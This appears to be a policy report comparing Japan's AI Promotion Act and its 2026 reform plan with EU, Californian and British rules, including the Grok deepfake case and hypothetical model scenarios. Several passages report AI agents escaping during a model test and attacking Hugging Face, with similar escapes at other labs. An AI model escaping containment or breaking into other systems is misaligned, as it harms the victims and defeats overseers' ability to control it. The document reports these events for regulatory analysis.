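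These figures show that Japan was behind, but they don't show that regulation would have kept it there. Japan had no AI-specific law when it fell behind, so the lack of one had not been enough to encourage use. Distrust partly explains the low use. The interim report cites a survey of 620 people who were undecided about generative AI or didn't want to use it. About 22% said they would want to use it if there were a way to monitor and audit its use, and similar shares said the same about privacy rules or a way to tell true information from false. Other respondents cared more about accuracy or wanted to know how AI would help them.

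The government accepted some of this. Kishida told the panels that safety was essential to wider use, and the outline of the Act lists both citizens' concerns about AI and the country's slow progress as reasons for legislating. The disagreement was about whether guidelines and advice would reassure people.

Ministers wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, a goal the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, called unshakeable at the February 2025 meeting. The goal is reasonable for start-ups, some of which told the consultation that heavy reporting duties would use up their staff and money. But a threshold set at the frontier would exempt almost all of them from such duties.

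As in Britain, a rule for models offered in the country, wherever they were trained, would give large developers little reason to move training abroad. FPF points out that data, computing power, talent and ease of doing business also affect where companies invest, so the gain from a light law is hard to isolate.

Some panel members who approved the report had reservations about putting growth first. One said at the same meeting that innovation and regulation need not conflict, but that when they do, the state's duty to protect life and property can outweigh short-term innovation. Another warned that a single serious accident could turn the public against AI.

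## How Japan has supervised developers under the 2025 Act

Japanese officials started using Article 16, the provision for inquiries and advice, before the AI Strategy Headquarters opened on 1 September 2025. The Act names no class of model, so they had to decide whom to ask and about what. They began with sexual deepfakes and the use of AI in hiring, both of which already worried the public.

### The first two studies

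Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) published a summary of both studies that month. In the first, officials checked about 50 websites that were said to produce sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could. The cloud companies hosting the others had cut them off, or told them to disable the feature, for breaking the hosts' terms of service. The remaining sites easily produced images that viewers could not tell from real photographs.

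Downloadable programs were harder to deal with, partly because they keep working on a user's computer whatever a cloud company does. Officials counted at least 10,000 that generate images or video and confirmed that some could make sexual deepfakes. The programs took more skill to install, but instructions circulated so widely that secondary-school pupils could follow them. Victims were increasingly ordinary people rather than celebrities. Because users mostly shared the images in closed online groups, officials thought they were probably not seeing the whole problem.

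For the hiring study, officials interviewed several leading developers of recruitment and staff-appraisal software, who described the steps they took to keep their systems fair and transparent. The officials found no major problem so far, but warned that some of the many newer interview systems might pay less attention to fairness. Companies that agree to an interview about fairness are likely to have good answers, so the finding is weak evidence about the rest.

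Both studies ended with a promise to keep monitoring and to consider countermeasures with the relevant ministries. Another Cabinet Office (内閣府) paper listed the next subjects for study, including AI developers' safety measures. This was the closest the programme came to the questions frontier companies must answer under European and Californian law, but developers in Japan could decline to answer.

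### Grok, from complaint to outcome

The best-documented case of officials approaching a single company began in late December 2025, when an "edit image" button appeared in Grok on the social network X. It let users alter any picture on the platform, and some used it to undress women and girls in photographs. Tokyo Weekender reported a backlash in Japan after one user asked for an image of an imperial princess in a bikini. X's Japanese company warned that it would permanently freeze the accounts of people who made or posted illegal content and would work with the police. The company held users responsible and did not change the tool at that point.

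On 16 January 2026 Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements and received no response. She said the government would promptly examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if the situation did not improve (Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026)). Officials had also sent X written questions about how it prevented violations of privacy and of people's rights over their own likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026), citing Bloomberg. A report carried by Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, said the government might issue guidance under the AI law if it saw no improvement.

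The Act itself provided no step beyond guidance, which X could have ignored without penalty. Any "legal measures" would have had to come from another statute.

On 14 January, Grok's developer, xAI, announced that it had stopped users from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This was two days before Onoda spoke, though officials may have sent their request earlier. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had meanwhile restricted access to Grok, which probably mattered more to the company than a request from Tokyo. Japanese officials said that the risk remained. The January reports mention neither a reply from X nor formal guidance, so the known result is a change that xAI made under pressure from several countries.

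The lack of a compute threshold made no difference in the Grok case, because the images were public, the victims could complain, and everyone knew which company ran the tool. Officials needed a power to require X to respond, regardless of how much compute had been used to train Grok.

### Guidelines that no one can break

On 19 December 2025, the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the guidelines that the Act requires. The public sent 377 comments on the draft during a one-week consultation from 5 to 11 December, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府). Some commenters wanted the government to require technology for identifying AI-generated content, which the draft requested only "as necessary". Others feared that tracing the owners of huge amounts of training data would hold back innovation, and wanted to leave the matter to businesses.

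The final guidelines leave most decisions to businesses, which take voluntary measures suited to their role and the AI concerned. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) notes that the guidelines set no mandatory standards and do not define "appropriateness", the quality they are meant to ensure. They cover overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan, which is clearer than the Act's "any person". But neither a foreign laboratory nor an official can tell from them what would count as falling short.

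The Cabinet Office's separate draft code on intellectual property, from August 2026, is a firmer kind of soft law. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reports that, under the draft, generative AI businesses should disclose how they collect training data. A business that does not follow one of the draft's principles should explain why. An advantage of this method, which regulators elsewhere call "comply or explain", is that a refusal leaves a public record. However, the code is not binding, and it covers copyright and similar rights, so it would give officials no information about dangerous capabilities.

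### A plan revised in seven months

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The September draft had promised annual revisions, according to GRIP's *How global companies can contend with Japan and EU AI guidance*, but ministers had already published a draft revision by June 2026. It highlighted the growing risk of AI-assisted cyber-attacks. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a Jiji Press report, says the drafters had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

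The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), whose official English text is dated 14 July, promises to run Article 16 studies "in a more agile manner" and to keep reviewing the Act itself. Under a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, ministries are to use highly capable AI to help check critical government systems for weaknesses. Most of the plan concerns the spread of AI through industry and government.

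Seven months is quick for a national plan, which supports the government's argument that soft law can keep up with the technology. But the plan directs only ministries, so the government could not examine a developer's unreleased model without the developer's consent.

### What companies report through the Hiroshima AI Process

Officials can also read reports that companies submit voluntarily. The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Since 2025 companies have been able to report on how they follow the code by answering a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions include how a company identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents.

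The process has no compute threshold either. Companies decide whether to file and how much to disclose, and no inspector checks their answers against their models. The reports make it easier to compare companies' stated policies, but they are much less useful for learning about a particular new model because they describe an organisation's general practice.

In a November 2026 proposal to the Cabinet Office working group, Anthropic's Japanese company said that companies' reports to the Hiroshima process should count towards any legal reporting duty, according to 日本時事新聞. It wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries. That would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but a general account of good practice could not replace prompt notice of a serious incident.

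### Japan's institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Like the UK institute, it advises and evaluates but does not regulate. In its 2025 report, the Japanese institute described a system in which the Cabinet Office and several ministries work together on policy, whereas Britain had put policy and technical decisions under one ministry.

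Some of the Japan AI Safety Institute's published work surveys the field. In October 2025 it released a study of the concrete effects of AI safety problems, commissioned from the security company NRI Secure Technologies and based on published literature and interviews. Its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists the country's strategies, action plans and institutions. These documents help a ministry understand the subject, but a ministry cannot use them to determine whether a newly released model can break into a network.

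The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, wanted it to do more. According to minutes published by Japan's Cabinet Office, Murakami told an expert meeting on 9 April 2026 that Japan needed its own criteria for evaluating AI in each field and a national ability to measure it. Murakami also described the institute as an intermediary that helps businesses using AI and the ministries supervising them settle what is acceptable while the technology is still changing. This is a sensible role for a body without powers, though it works only with businesses that want the help.

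Onoda told the same meeting that the government was already adding staff. The institute's planned size is less certain. *¥1 Trillion and AI Agents*, a column by Hamamoto on a Japanese company's website, gives a goal of about 200 people, which it calls the scale of the UK institute. The second Basic Plan promises to recruit more technical specialists, but its passage on the institute sets no number.

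That plan also indicates how much work the institute still had to do in July 2026, including preparing environments for evaluating models and creating a way to get the results to the ministries that write the rules. Access to models was also a problem. If the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, Japan's testers had to rely on what others found while Japan revised its plan with the Mythos models in mind.

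### Businesses that did not cooperate

By spring 2026 some of the government's advisers doubted that requests were enough. At the April meeting Naoto Ikegai, a law professor who had helped write the stricter 2024 outline, called Article 16 a framework for gathering information voluntarily and said the difficulty was making its guidance effective. The lawyer Atsushi Okada, who had also contributed to that outline, wanted the government to make full use of the existing law first, and to use its power of inquiry quickly against malicious violations of rights.

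Miho Naganuma of the business federation Keidanren was more cautious in a written submission. Naganuma wrote that businesses were already improving their own safeguards, and that a system for sharing information about AI should build on the experience of cybersecurity without duplicating its rules.

Six months later the working group on the law heard that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not in others. Its outline of 18 November recorded that officials had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that in some cases businesses had not cooperated. The outline did not identify the businesses or the inquiries, or give their number. X's silence in January fits the description, but nothing published links it to the outline.

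The admission is a single sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence of how often the system failed. The outline also does not distinguish a small deepfake site that ignores a letter from a frontier laboratory that withholds its test results, which is a different problem. But the admission comes from the side that ran the inquiries, and it weakens the 2025 argument that companies in Japan take compliance so seriously that penalties are unnecessary. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reported that by 27 November a government panel had outlined a bill to add penalties.

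### Inquiries into harm that has not happened

Penalties for not responding would help only when officials know what to ask and whom. In October 2026 a member of the working group said that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, and asked whether officials could demand a report when there was only a risk of infringement (日本時事新聞). The objection holds for the part of Article 16 under which officials analyse a particular case and act on it, but the article also allows general studies of trends. The hiring study was one of these, and it went ahead although officials had found no major harm.

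Visible harm makes investigation much easier. In the Grok case, it identified the company, provided evidence and created public pressure that gave some force to an unenforceable request. The deepfake study also depended on visible harm, since news reports and a charity that supports victims helped officials judge how far the problem had spread. The study was useful because it showed that cloud companies could shut down most of the websites and that downloadable programs were the harder part of the problem, without imposing paperwork on developers who had nothing to do with either.

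A model that could help someone make a biological weapon has no victims until someone uses it. The evidence of the danger would be in the developer's own test results, and nobody outside would know to complain. If officials knew that a developer was training such a model, they could include the developer in a general survey of safety measures, but it could refuse or answer in general terms. It would also face little public pressure, because there would be no scandal.

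Another member noted that Japan's sectoral laws mostly apply close to the point of use, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a model test. If a laboratory in Tokyo had been running the test, the AI Promotion Act would not have required it to tell the government that its agents had escaped. Officials could have opened an inquiry once the victim found out, but the laboratory could have declined to answer their questions.

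## Japan's 2026 plan to regulate AI by performance and domestic use

In autumn 2026 a Cabinet Office working group planned to give Japanese officials binding powers over a small class of AI companies. In 2025 the government had postponed deciding how to identify such companies. The group settled on two tests, how capable a company's AI is and how much people use it in Japan, but by the end of November it had not set a numerical threshold for either.

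### The working group

In August, *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026) advised companies to treat the existing rules as transitional. In October, the chief cabinet secretary, who coordinates policy across ministries, called for a review of AI law because of the risks from high-performance models, according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi publicly backed the review on 9 November at an AI security conference hosted by the French government.

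George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the group. Three of the other six members, Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai, had worked on the 2024 outline (殿村 et al.) that proposed designating large developers by law. The remaining members are Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo, Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA, and Miho Naganuma of Keidanren.

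At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation was no longer enough. The minutes, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, don't name later speakers. One member thought it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Others wanted to leave privacy and sectoral matters to existing laws. Someone warned that if Japan couldn't enforce its rules abroad, only Japanese companies would bear the burden.

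Members also asked what to do when public safety was at stake, and raised emergency orders and direct penalties as possibilities. Another difficulty was open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify, because officials can't enforce a duty on developers without knowing who they are.

### One cell of a grid

On 11 November officials presented a two-by-two grid that separated AI systems above a certain level of performance from other systems, and "specified" risks from other risks. The officials saw a strong need for hard law in only one of the four cells.

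| | Specified risks | Other risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI above a certain performance | New hard law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

A week later the officials described the specified risks more closely. These were the misuse of AI for cyber-attacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and AI behaving unexpectedly and causing serious disruption. The new law would apply to the provider of a highly capable model that helped someone break into a power company's network, but a victim of libel written by the same model would rely on existing law. A simple program that makes deepfakes would fall outside the new law entirely, so the plan would not address the problem that officials had studied first under Article 16.

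The choice of measure matters most in the bottom-left cell, which covers weaker AI and specified risks. If a company trained a small model that was unusually good at hacking, a law that measured performance by training compute would put the model in that cell, and the company would have no new duties. Measuring performance by tests of hacking skill would move the model up a row, leaving in the cell only systems that can't give an attacker much help. The grid therefore fits a capability threshold better than a compute threshold, though the officials had not chosen between them.

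Officials also separated companies that provide AI as a service from people who use it. Criminal and sectoral laws already cover much of what users do, but officials found no equivalent for providers and decided to work on rules for providers first. They did not settle how to treat research, development and service, which are separate stages with different risks.

Their draft then listed four things to write into law:

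- a duty on the companies concerned to keep their AI safe against the specified risks
- reports from companies to the government
- a power to recommend measures to a company
- a power to order them, with penalties for disobedience

### What six companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies the same day: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sakana AI is a start-up, and SB Intuitions develops Japanese language models for the SoftBank group. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI. The lack of OpenAI's paper is a significant gap because, according to Jiji Press, the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

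Anthropic's Japanese company told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". According to 日本時事新聞, it supported government oversight and clear rules for frontier developers alone, with binding duties such as reporting serious incidents and publishing a risk report every six months. Anthropic also had an interest in this position, because it already has legal duties in California and Europe, and rules that accepted the same paperwork would add little work.

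Google argued against a rigid approach and asked Japan not to impose duties that apply before a company offers its AI. If the government wanted incident reports, Google thought they should fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and focus on cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every business, regardless of its size, its home country or whether it publishes its model weights.

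Google's limit on reporting would keep the number of reports down, but it might exclude an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even if the agents launched it from a laboratory in Tokyo, because the target was outside Japan. It would also exclude an escape that somebody stopped in time. Officials would then learn of a containment failure only if it hurt somebody in Japan.

SB Intuitions, worried about cost and competition, asked the government to request only the information it needed and to avoid heavy demands for trade secrets. It also asked for rules that apply equally wherever a provider or its servers are located, because otherwise companies that took precautions in Japan would pay for them while foreign rivals did not. This argument serves a Japanese model developer's interests, but it is sound, and at least one member had made it in October.

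### The outline of 18 November

Officials circulated an outline of the group's conclusions on 18 November, a week after the hearing, through an exchange of papers rather than a meeting. The outline included several of the companies' points, with commitments to harmonise with foreign rules, protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate filings and include foreign services.

On timing, the outline was closer to Google's position than to Anthropic's. It didn't require regular risk reports, and it placed the duties on companies that provide information-processing services using AI. A company would have to do some safety work before launch to meet these duties, but the outline didn't require it to show that work to anyone before the public could use the model.

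The officials wrote that the 2025 policy of promoting AI did not need to change and that regulating the development and use of AI as such was "not appropriate." A new law would be an exception, for risks that existing law can't handle or that could do harm on an unprecedented scale.

Under the outline, a company would also have to report serious harm when it occurred, and the government could demand information from companies. Officials wanted to gather information quickly when serious harm had occurred or was likely. Covering likely harm would meet the objection, raised in October, that Article 16 seems to require an actual infringement. But a company that discovered a danger before harming anyone would apparently have no duty to report it, so the government would have to learn of the danger some other way before it could demand information.

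The other addition was a larger role for Japan's institute, though the outline did not define that role. Faisal reports that the institute would assess models' capabilities and whether their safeguards are adequate. The UK institute does similar work, but in Japan a bad assessment could lead to a legal order.

### How an indirect penalty works

The officials chose an indirect penalty, which would punish a company for defying the government and not for the unsafe conduct itself. For example, if a company released a powerful model without any safeguard against requests for help with a biological weapon, a law with direct penalties could punish the release. Under the Japanese plan, the company would have broken its safety duty but would face punishment only if it then defied the government.

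Officials would first ask the company for information. If they judged its measures inadequate, they would recommend changes. If the company ignored the recommendations, they would issue an order, and only a company that disobeyed the order would face a penalty. The plan makes refusing to report a separate offence, because the rest of the process depends on the information.

The outline was slightly inconsistent about what would trigger penalties. One passage attached them to ignoring a recommendation or a request for a report, while the list of contents attached them to breaking the reporting duty or an order. Later press reports all put the order before the penalty, so the second version seems to have prevailed. The difference matters to companies because a recommendation backed by a penalty would in effect be binding.

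In 2025 the government resisted penalties partly because lawmakers need time to define exactly what they punish. With an indirect penalty, which applies only when a company disobeys an order, the statute can use a general phrase such as "measures to ensure safety", and the order specifies what the company must do. Nobody would go to court over the meaning of "adequate" without first receiving a specific warning. This is a practical solution for a technology whose safeguards change every few months.

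This process can be slow, because a company can wait for each step while people continue to use the model. The delay matters little if the company can fix a fault on its own servers the following week, but it matters a great deal if the company is about to publish the model's weights. The members who raised emergency orders in October had such cases in mind, or at least cases where public safety was at risk, but the outline did not include emergency orders in its list of legal powers.

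### Performance and use in Japan

The outline has two tests for deciding which providers have duties. The performance test covers providers whose AI has abilities that could be central to causing serious harm. Officials would consider excluding services whose specifications make them low-risk, such as those built for a single purpose.

A model plays a "central part" in an attack if the attacker couldn't have carried it out without the model, or could have done so only much more slowly. Explaining what a computer virus is, which almost any chatbot can do, wouldn't count. The standard is sensible in principle but harder to apply, because testers need to know what the attacker could have done alone, and that varies with the attacker. A model that adds nothing for a professional hacker may help a teenager a lot.

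The exclusion for specialised services also needs careful drafting. A tool that summarises contracts is specialised and harmless, but a specialised model that designs proteins could be more dangerous than a general chatbot if misused. The outline's wording allows for this because it excludes services for being low-risk and gives specialised services as an example. A hurried drafter could easily exclude all specialised services instead.

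The officials included a test of domestic use because they thought a Japanese law should apply only to services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and that the level of use there would help a company recognise that it had legal duties. They thought the law should "naturally" apply to a foreign service that people in Japan used to a certain extent. The test is clearer than the Act's "any person" and meets SB Intuitions' request.

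Use in Japan is a good basis for jurisdiction but a poor measure of danger. Someone in another country could use a model with no Japanese customers to attack a hospital in Osaka, and a single terrorist could be enough to cause harm whether the service has a hundred users in Japan or ten million. A large user base does show that the company has business in Japan to protect, which gives it a reason to obey. That may be a better justification for the test than the one officials gave.

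The outline also covered companies that build someone else's model into their own products. Under the outline, the upstream provider was expected to take the safety measures. It called for caution about imposing the same duties on a company that only builds in AI whose safety the law already secures. In most cases this puts the duty on the company that can fix the model, but it works less well for open models. If a Japanese company runs a downloaded Chinese model for its customers, the upstream developer may provide no service in Japan. The law would then not secure the model's safety upstream, and the Japanese company could itself count as the provider.

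### No number yet

The group had the European and American figures, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, from its first meeting. The member who expected compute requirements to fall wanted a category based on measured ability as well, without rejecting compute. If, for example, better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would take 5 × 10^24 in 2028. It would then fall below the European figure despite being just as capable.

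The outline of 18 November set no figures, including for compute, user numbers or fines, and gave no date for a bill. On 27 November officials presented the outline of a draft bill to the working group. The news agency Kyodo, in a report relayed by IT Home (2026) in *日本拟修改人工智能法*, described the bill's targets as companies with a certain number of users in Japan that provide high-performance AI capable of causing serious incidents. The detailed criteria were still to come.

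Kyodo reported that the safety duty would require companies to make their AI refuse questions that could assist terrorism, such as how to carry out a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon. Companies would also have to prevent unexpected behaviour such as intrusion into another company's servers. The duty to refuse needs an exception for people who defend networks, because they ask many of the same questions as attackers. Faisal reports that providers of AI with offensive cyber abilities would have to verify their users, which could be how the drafters plan to tell defenders from attackers.

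### The reported fines and prison terms

According to Faisal's article, a business that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals could face up to a year in prison. Officials could inspect a company's premises if its safeguards seemed inadequate, punish false reports, and publicly name companies that did not follow recommendations or orders.

These details need some caution because they come from a secondary account, an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan. Jiji's report, which Tuoi Tre News carried in full, and Kyodo's, as IT Home relayed it, both mention punishment for disobeying orders but give no amount. The sequence Faisal describes agrees with both agencies' reports, and the numbers would be unremarkable in a Japanese regulatory statute. The details are best read as what the government was reportedly planning at the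 end of November, and they could change before the bill reaches the Diet.

The reported maximum fine of 100 million yen, if correct, is small, and a frontier laboratory could easily pay it. The working group's comparison put the maximum at $1 million in California and at 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros in the EU. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion in the EU, more than 2,000 times the reported Japanese maximum. Prison is a more serious threat to an employee in Tokyo than to an executive in California, against whom a Japanese court would struggle to enforce a sentence.

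Being publicly named may hurt a company more than the financial penalty, because a bank or ministry would find it hard to keep buying from a company the government had listed as defying a safety order. This gives Japan some leverage over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which want Japanese business customers. If people mainly download DeepSeek's models and run them elsewhere, Japan has less leverage over that company, which Faisal says the plan would also cover. According to IT Home, Kyodo reported on 11 November that how to protect Japanese users if the law extended to American companies was still unresolved. None of the powers reported since then would let officials block a service.

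### Whether a company can tell that the law applies to it

In response to the October warning that uncertainty could make companies hold back, the officials wrote into the outline that any duties should be predictable and the criteria should be clear, and the plan can be judged by that standard.

The largest providers can easily tell whether the plan covers them. OpenAI doesn't need a numerical threshold to know that ChatGPT is capable and popular in Japan. Companies near the line will find it harder to tell, and they are the ones likely to hold back.

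Suppose the law sets its threshold at one million users in Japan (an invented figure). A developer has 950,000 users of its own chatbot there and also sells access to its model to 200 Japanese businesses, whose products reach another three million people. Whether the law applies depends on whether those people count as the developer's users or the businesses' users. The developer may not know how many there are. A one-sentence rule could settle this, but nobody had written one by the end of November.

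Performance is harder to determine because test results come only after training and depend on which tests officials accept. If the tests aren't published, a company would have to guess what Japan's institute will conclude.

According to Faisal, the government would designate certain developers as "specified service providers", judging them by how many users they have and how capable their AI is. Japan's law on digital platforms already uses designation. This approach might spare developers from guessing whether the rules apply to them, because the government would tell them. A company deciding whether to launch in Japan would still be unsure whether it would later be designated.

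Designation also affects how early the duties begin. A new model has no users in Japan on the day of its release. If the government designated each service separately, the law would cover a new model only after many people were using it. If it designates companies, as Faisal describes, a developer already on the list could owe duties for its next model from the day of its release. Whether those duties would also cover training and testing depends on a choice that officials had left open on 11 November. Either way, the law would not cover a laboratory that had a dangerous model but no product in Japan.

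A compute figure could fill part of this gap as an early signal, and capability tests could decide the matter later. The Japanese outline does not rule this out.

The government had planned to publish its complete reform plan by the end of the year, according to Kyodo, and Jiji reported that it wanted to finalise the bill early. Faisal expects the bill in the ordinary session of the Diet that opens in January 2027. Ministers could leave the performance standard and the user figure to a cabinet order, as one adviser suggested in 2024 for a compute threshold. That would make the numbers easy to update, but the Diet would vote on the duties and penalties before anyone outside the government knew exactly which companies they covered.

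## The same two models under EU, Californian, British and Japanese rules

Two hypothetical models help compare what each set of rules would require. A large foreign company with an annual turnover of $20 billion trains Model A with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It sells access to the model in Europe, California, Britain and Japan, where it has three million users. A small foreign company trains Model B with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixtieth as much, and publishes the weights for anyone to download. Model B is unusually good at cyberattack tasks.

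If Model A trains for 100 days at a steady 3 × 10^24 operations a day, it passes the European threshold of 10^25 on the fourth day and the Californian threshold of 10^26 on the thirty-fourth. The same machines would finish training Model B in under two days, using half as many operations as the European threshold and a twentieth as many as the Californian one.

After each release, an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers for two weeks. The attack costs €30 million but injures nobody. Officials then send the developer questions, which it refuses to answer. In the tables, "nothing" means AI law gives the developer no duty at that stage. The last column is based on the Japanese outline of November 2026 and press reports about it, so it could change.

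| Model A | EU | California | Britain | Japan's present Act | Japan's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Publish a safety framework, but give no notice of the run | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Release | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and keep documentation | Publish a report on the model | Nothing | Cooperate with government measures, with no penalty | Take safety measures |
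| Hospital attack | Report it to the AI Office | Nothing, because the harm is too small | Nothing | Nothing, though officials can ask questions | Report it to the government |
| Refusal to answer | Fine of up to $600 million and possible limits on sale | Court enforcement of a subpoena | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty, reportedly up to 100 million yen |

| Model B | EU | California | Britain | Japan's present Act | Japan's draft |
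| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Release | Copyright policy and training-data summary, or more if the Commission designates the model | Nothing | Nothing | Cooperate with government measures, with no penalty | Take safety measures, if enough people in Japan use it |
| Hospital attack | Nothing, unless the Commission has designated the model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, though officials can ask questions | Report it, if the law covers the company |
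| Refusal to answer | Fine of up to €15 million | Court enforcement of a subpoena | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty, if the law covers the company |

### Training and release

Only the EU would require the company to tell officials about Model A during training. A company that has booked 100 days of computing knows in advance that the model will pass the threshold, so the two-week notice deadline could fall before the run begins. The company can submit arguments against the classification with the notice, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

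California mostly requires companies to publish information. Besides the safety framework and the release and incident reports, Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists a duty to send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. None of these duties requires a company to announce a training run. Officials might hear of Model A early if the company was already using it internally and had assessed the risks, but a threshold alone doesn't give a government advance notice.

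Model B is below both figures, though the European result depends on how its developer made the training data. If the developer had used another 6 × 10^24 FLOP to write training text with an older model, the EU would count that compute too. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have the same EU duties as Model A's developer.

At release, the EU requires the provider of Model A to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the risks found. California's report includes the model's intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds largely the same contents in the state laws and in a draft federal bill. Neither the EU nor California makes a company wait for official approval. If the company agreed to let the UK institute test Model A, British officials might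 know more about its hacking skill than Californian officials do.

Some EU rules do apply to Model B. The AI Office generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, and Model B used 50 times that. Providers of such models normally have to keep technical documentation, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes an exemption for models under a free and open-source licence. If Model B's licence qualified, its developer would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but neither would help officials find out that the model could hack a hospital.

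The Commission could designate Model B as posing systemic risk because of what it can do, which would bring in the heavier duties. The Commission would first have to learn of the model's abilities, perhaps from a government institute that had tested the published weights. By then people would have downloaded copies, and the designation would bind the company but not affect those copies.

Model B would fall outside Japan's draft for a different reason. It might well meet a test of ability, but the company might have no users in Japan to count, because people who download the weights and run them at home aren't obviously users of its service. If a Japanese business offered Model B to its own customers, that business could become the provider with the safety duty.

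### The hospital attack and the unanswered letter

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack would probably qualify, so the developer of Model A would have to report it. Californian law counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The €30 million attack, which hurt nobody, would fall far short of this, so the developer would have nothing to report in California even though Model A is three times over the compute threshold.

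New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal draft wouldn't require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so it could cover an escape that somebody stopped in time. The draft is presented as a starting point for discussion, and its prospects are uncertain.

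If the developer ignored the officials' letter, the EU could respond most strongly. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Model A's developer, 3% is $600 million. The power to request information covers all general-purpose models, so Model B's developer could be fined up to €15 million, which might ruin a small company. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

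Besides the penalties in SB 53, California has an older power that doesn't depend on compute. Its attorney general can serve an investigative subpoena on either company and ask a court to enforce it. The investigation would have to concern a possible breach of Californian law, and enforcement against a small company abroad would be slow.

Britain has no such power specific to AI, but the Information Commissioner can demand answers about personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority can act against companies that mislead consumers. Neither power is suited to finding out how well a model did in its developer's hacking tests.

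Japan's draft would also punish a refusal, but the reported maximum fine is roughly a thousandth of the fine the EU could impose on Model A's developer.

### Enforcement so far

The tables show what the law allows, but officials have used little of it so far. Although the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff then, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK institute, which has no power to compel anything, had about three times as many technical experts.

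On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. No fine had been reported by the start of December, but the threshold still had a practical effect, because the office could use it to decide which companies should get the extra questions.

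The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 severely tested both systems, and neither did well. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to 第一财经's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business news report. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, and the agents escaped during a test.

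The attack did not meet the reporting threshold in California's SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. A month later OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the request was narrow, covering only conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information.

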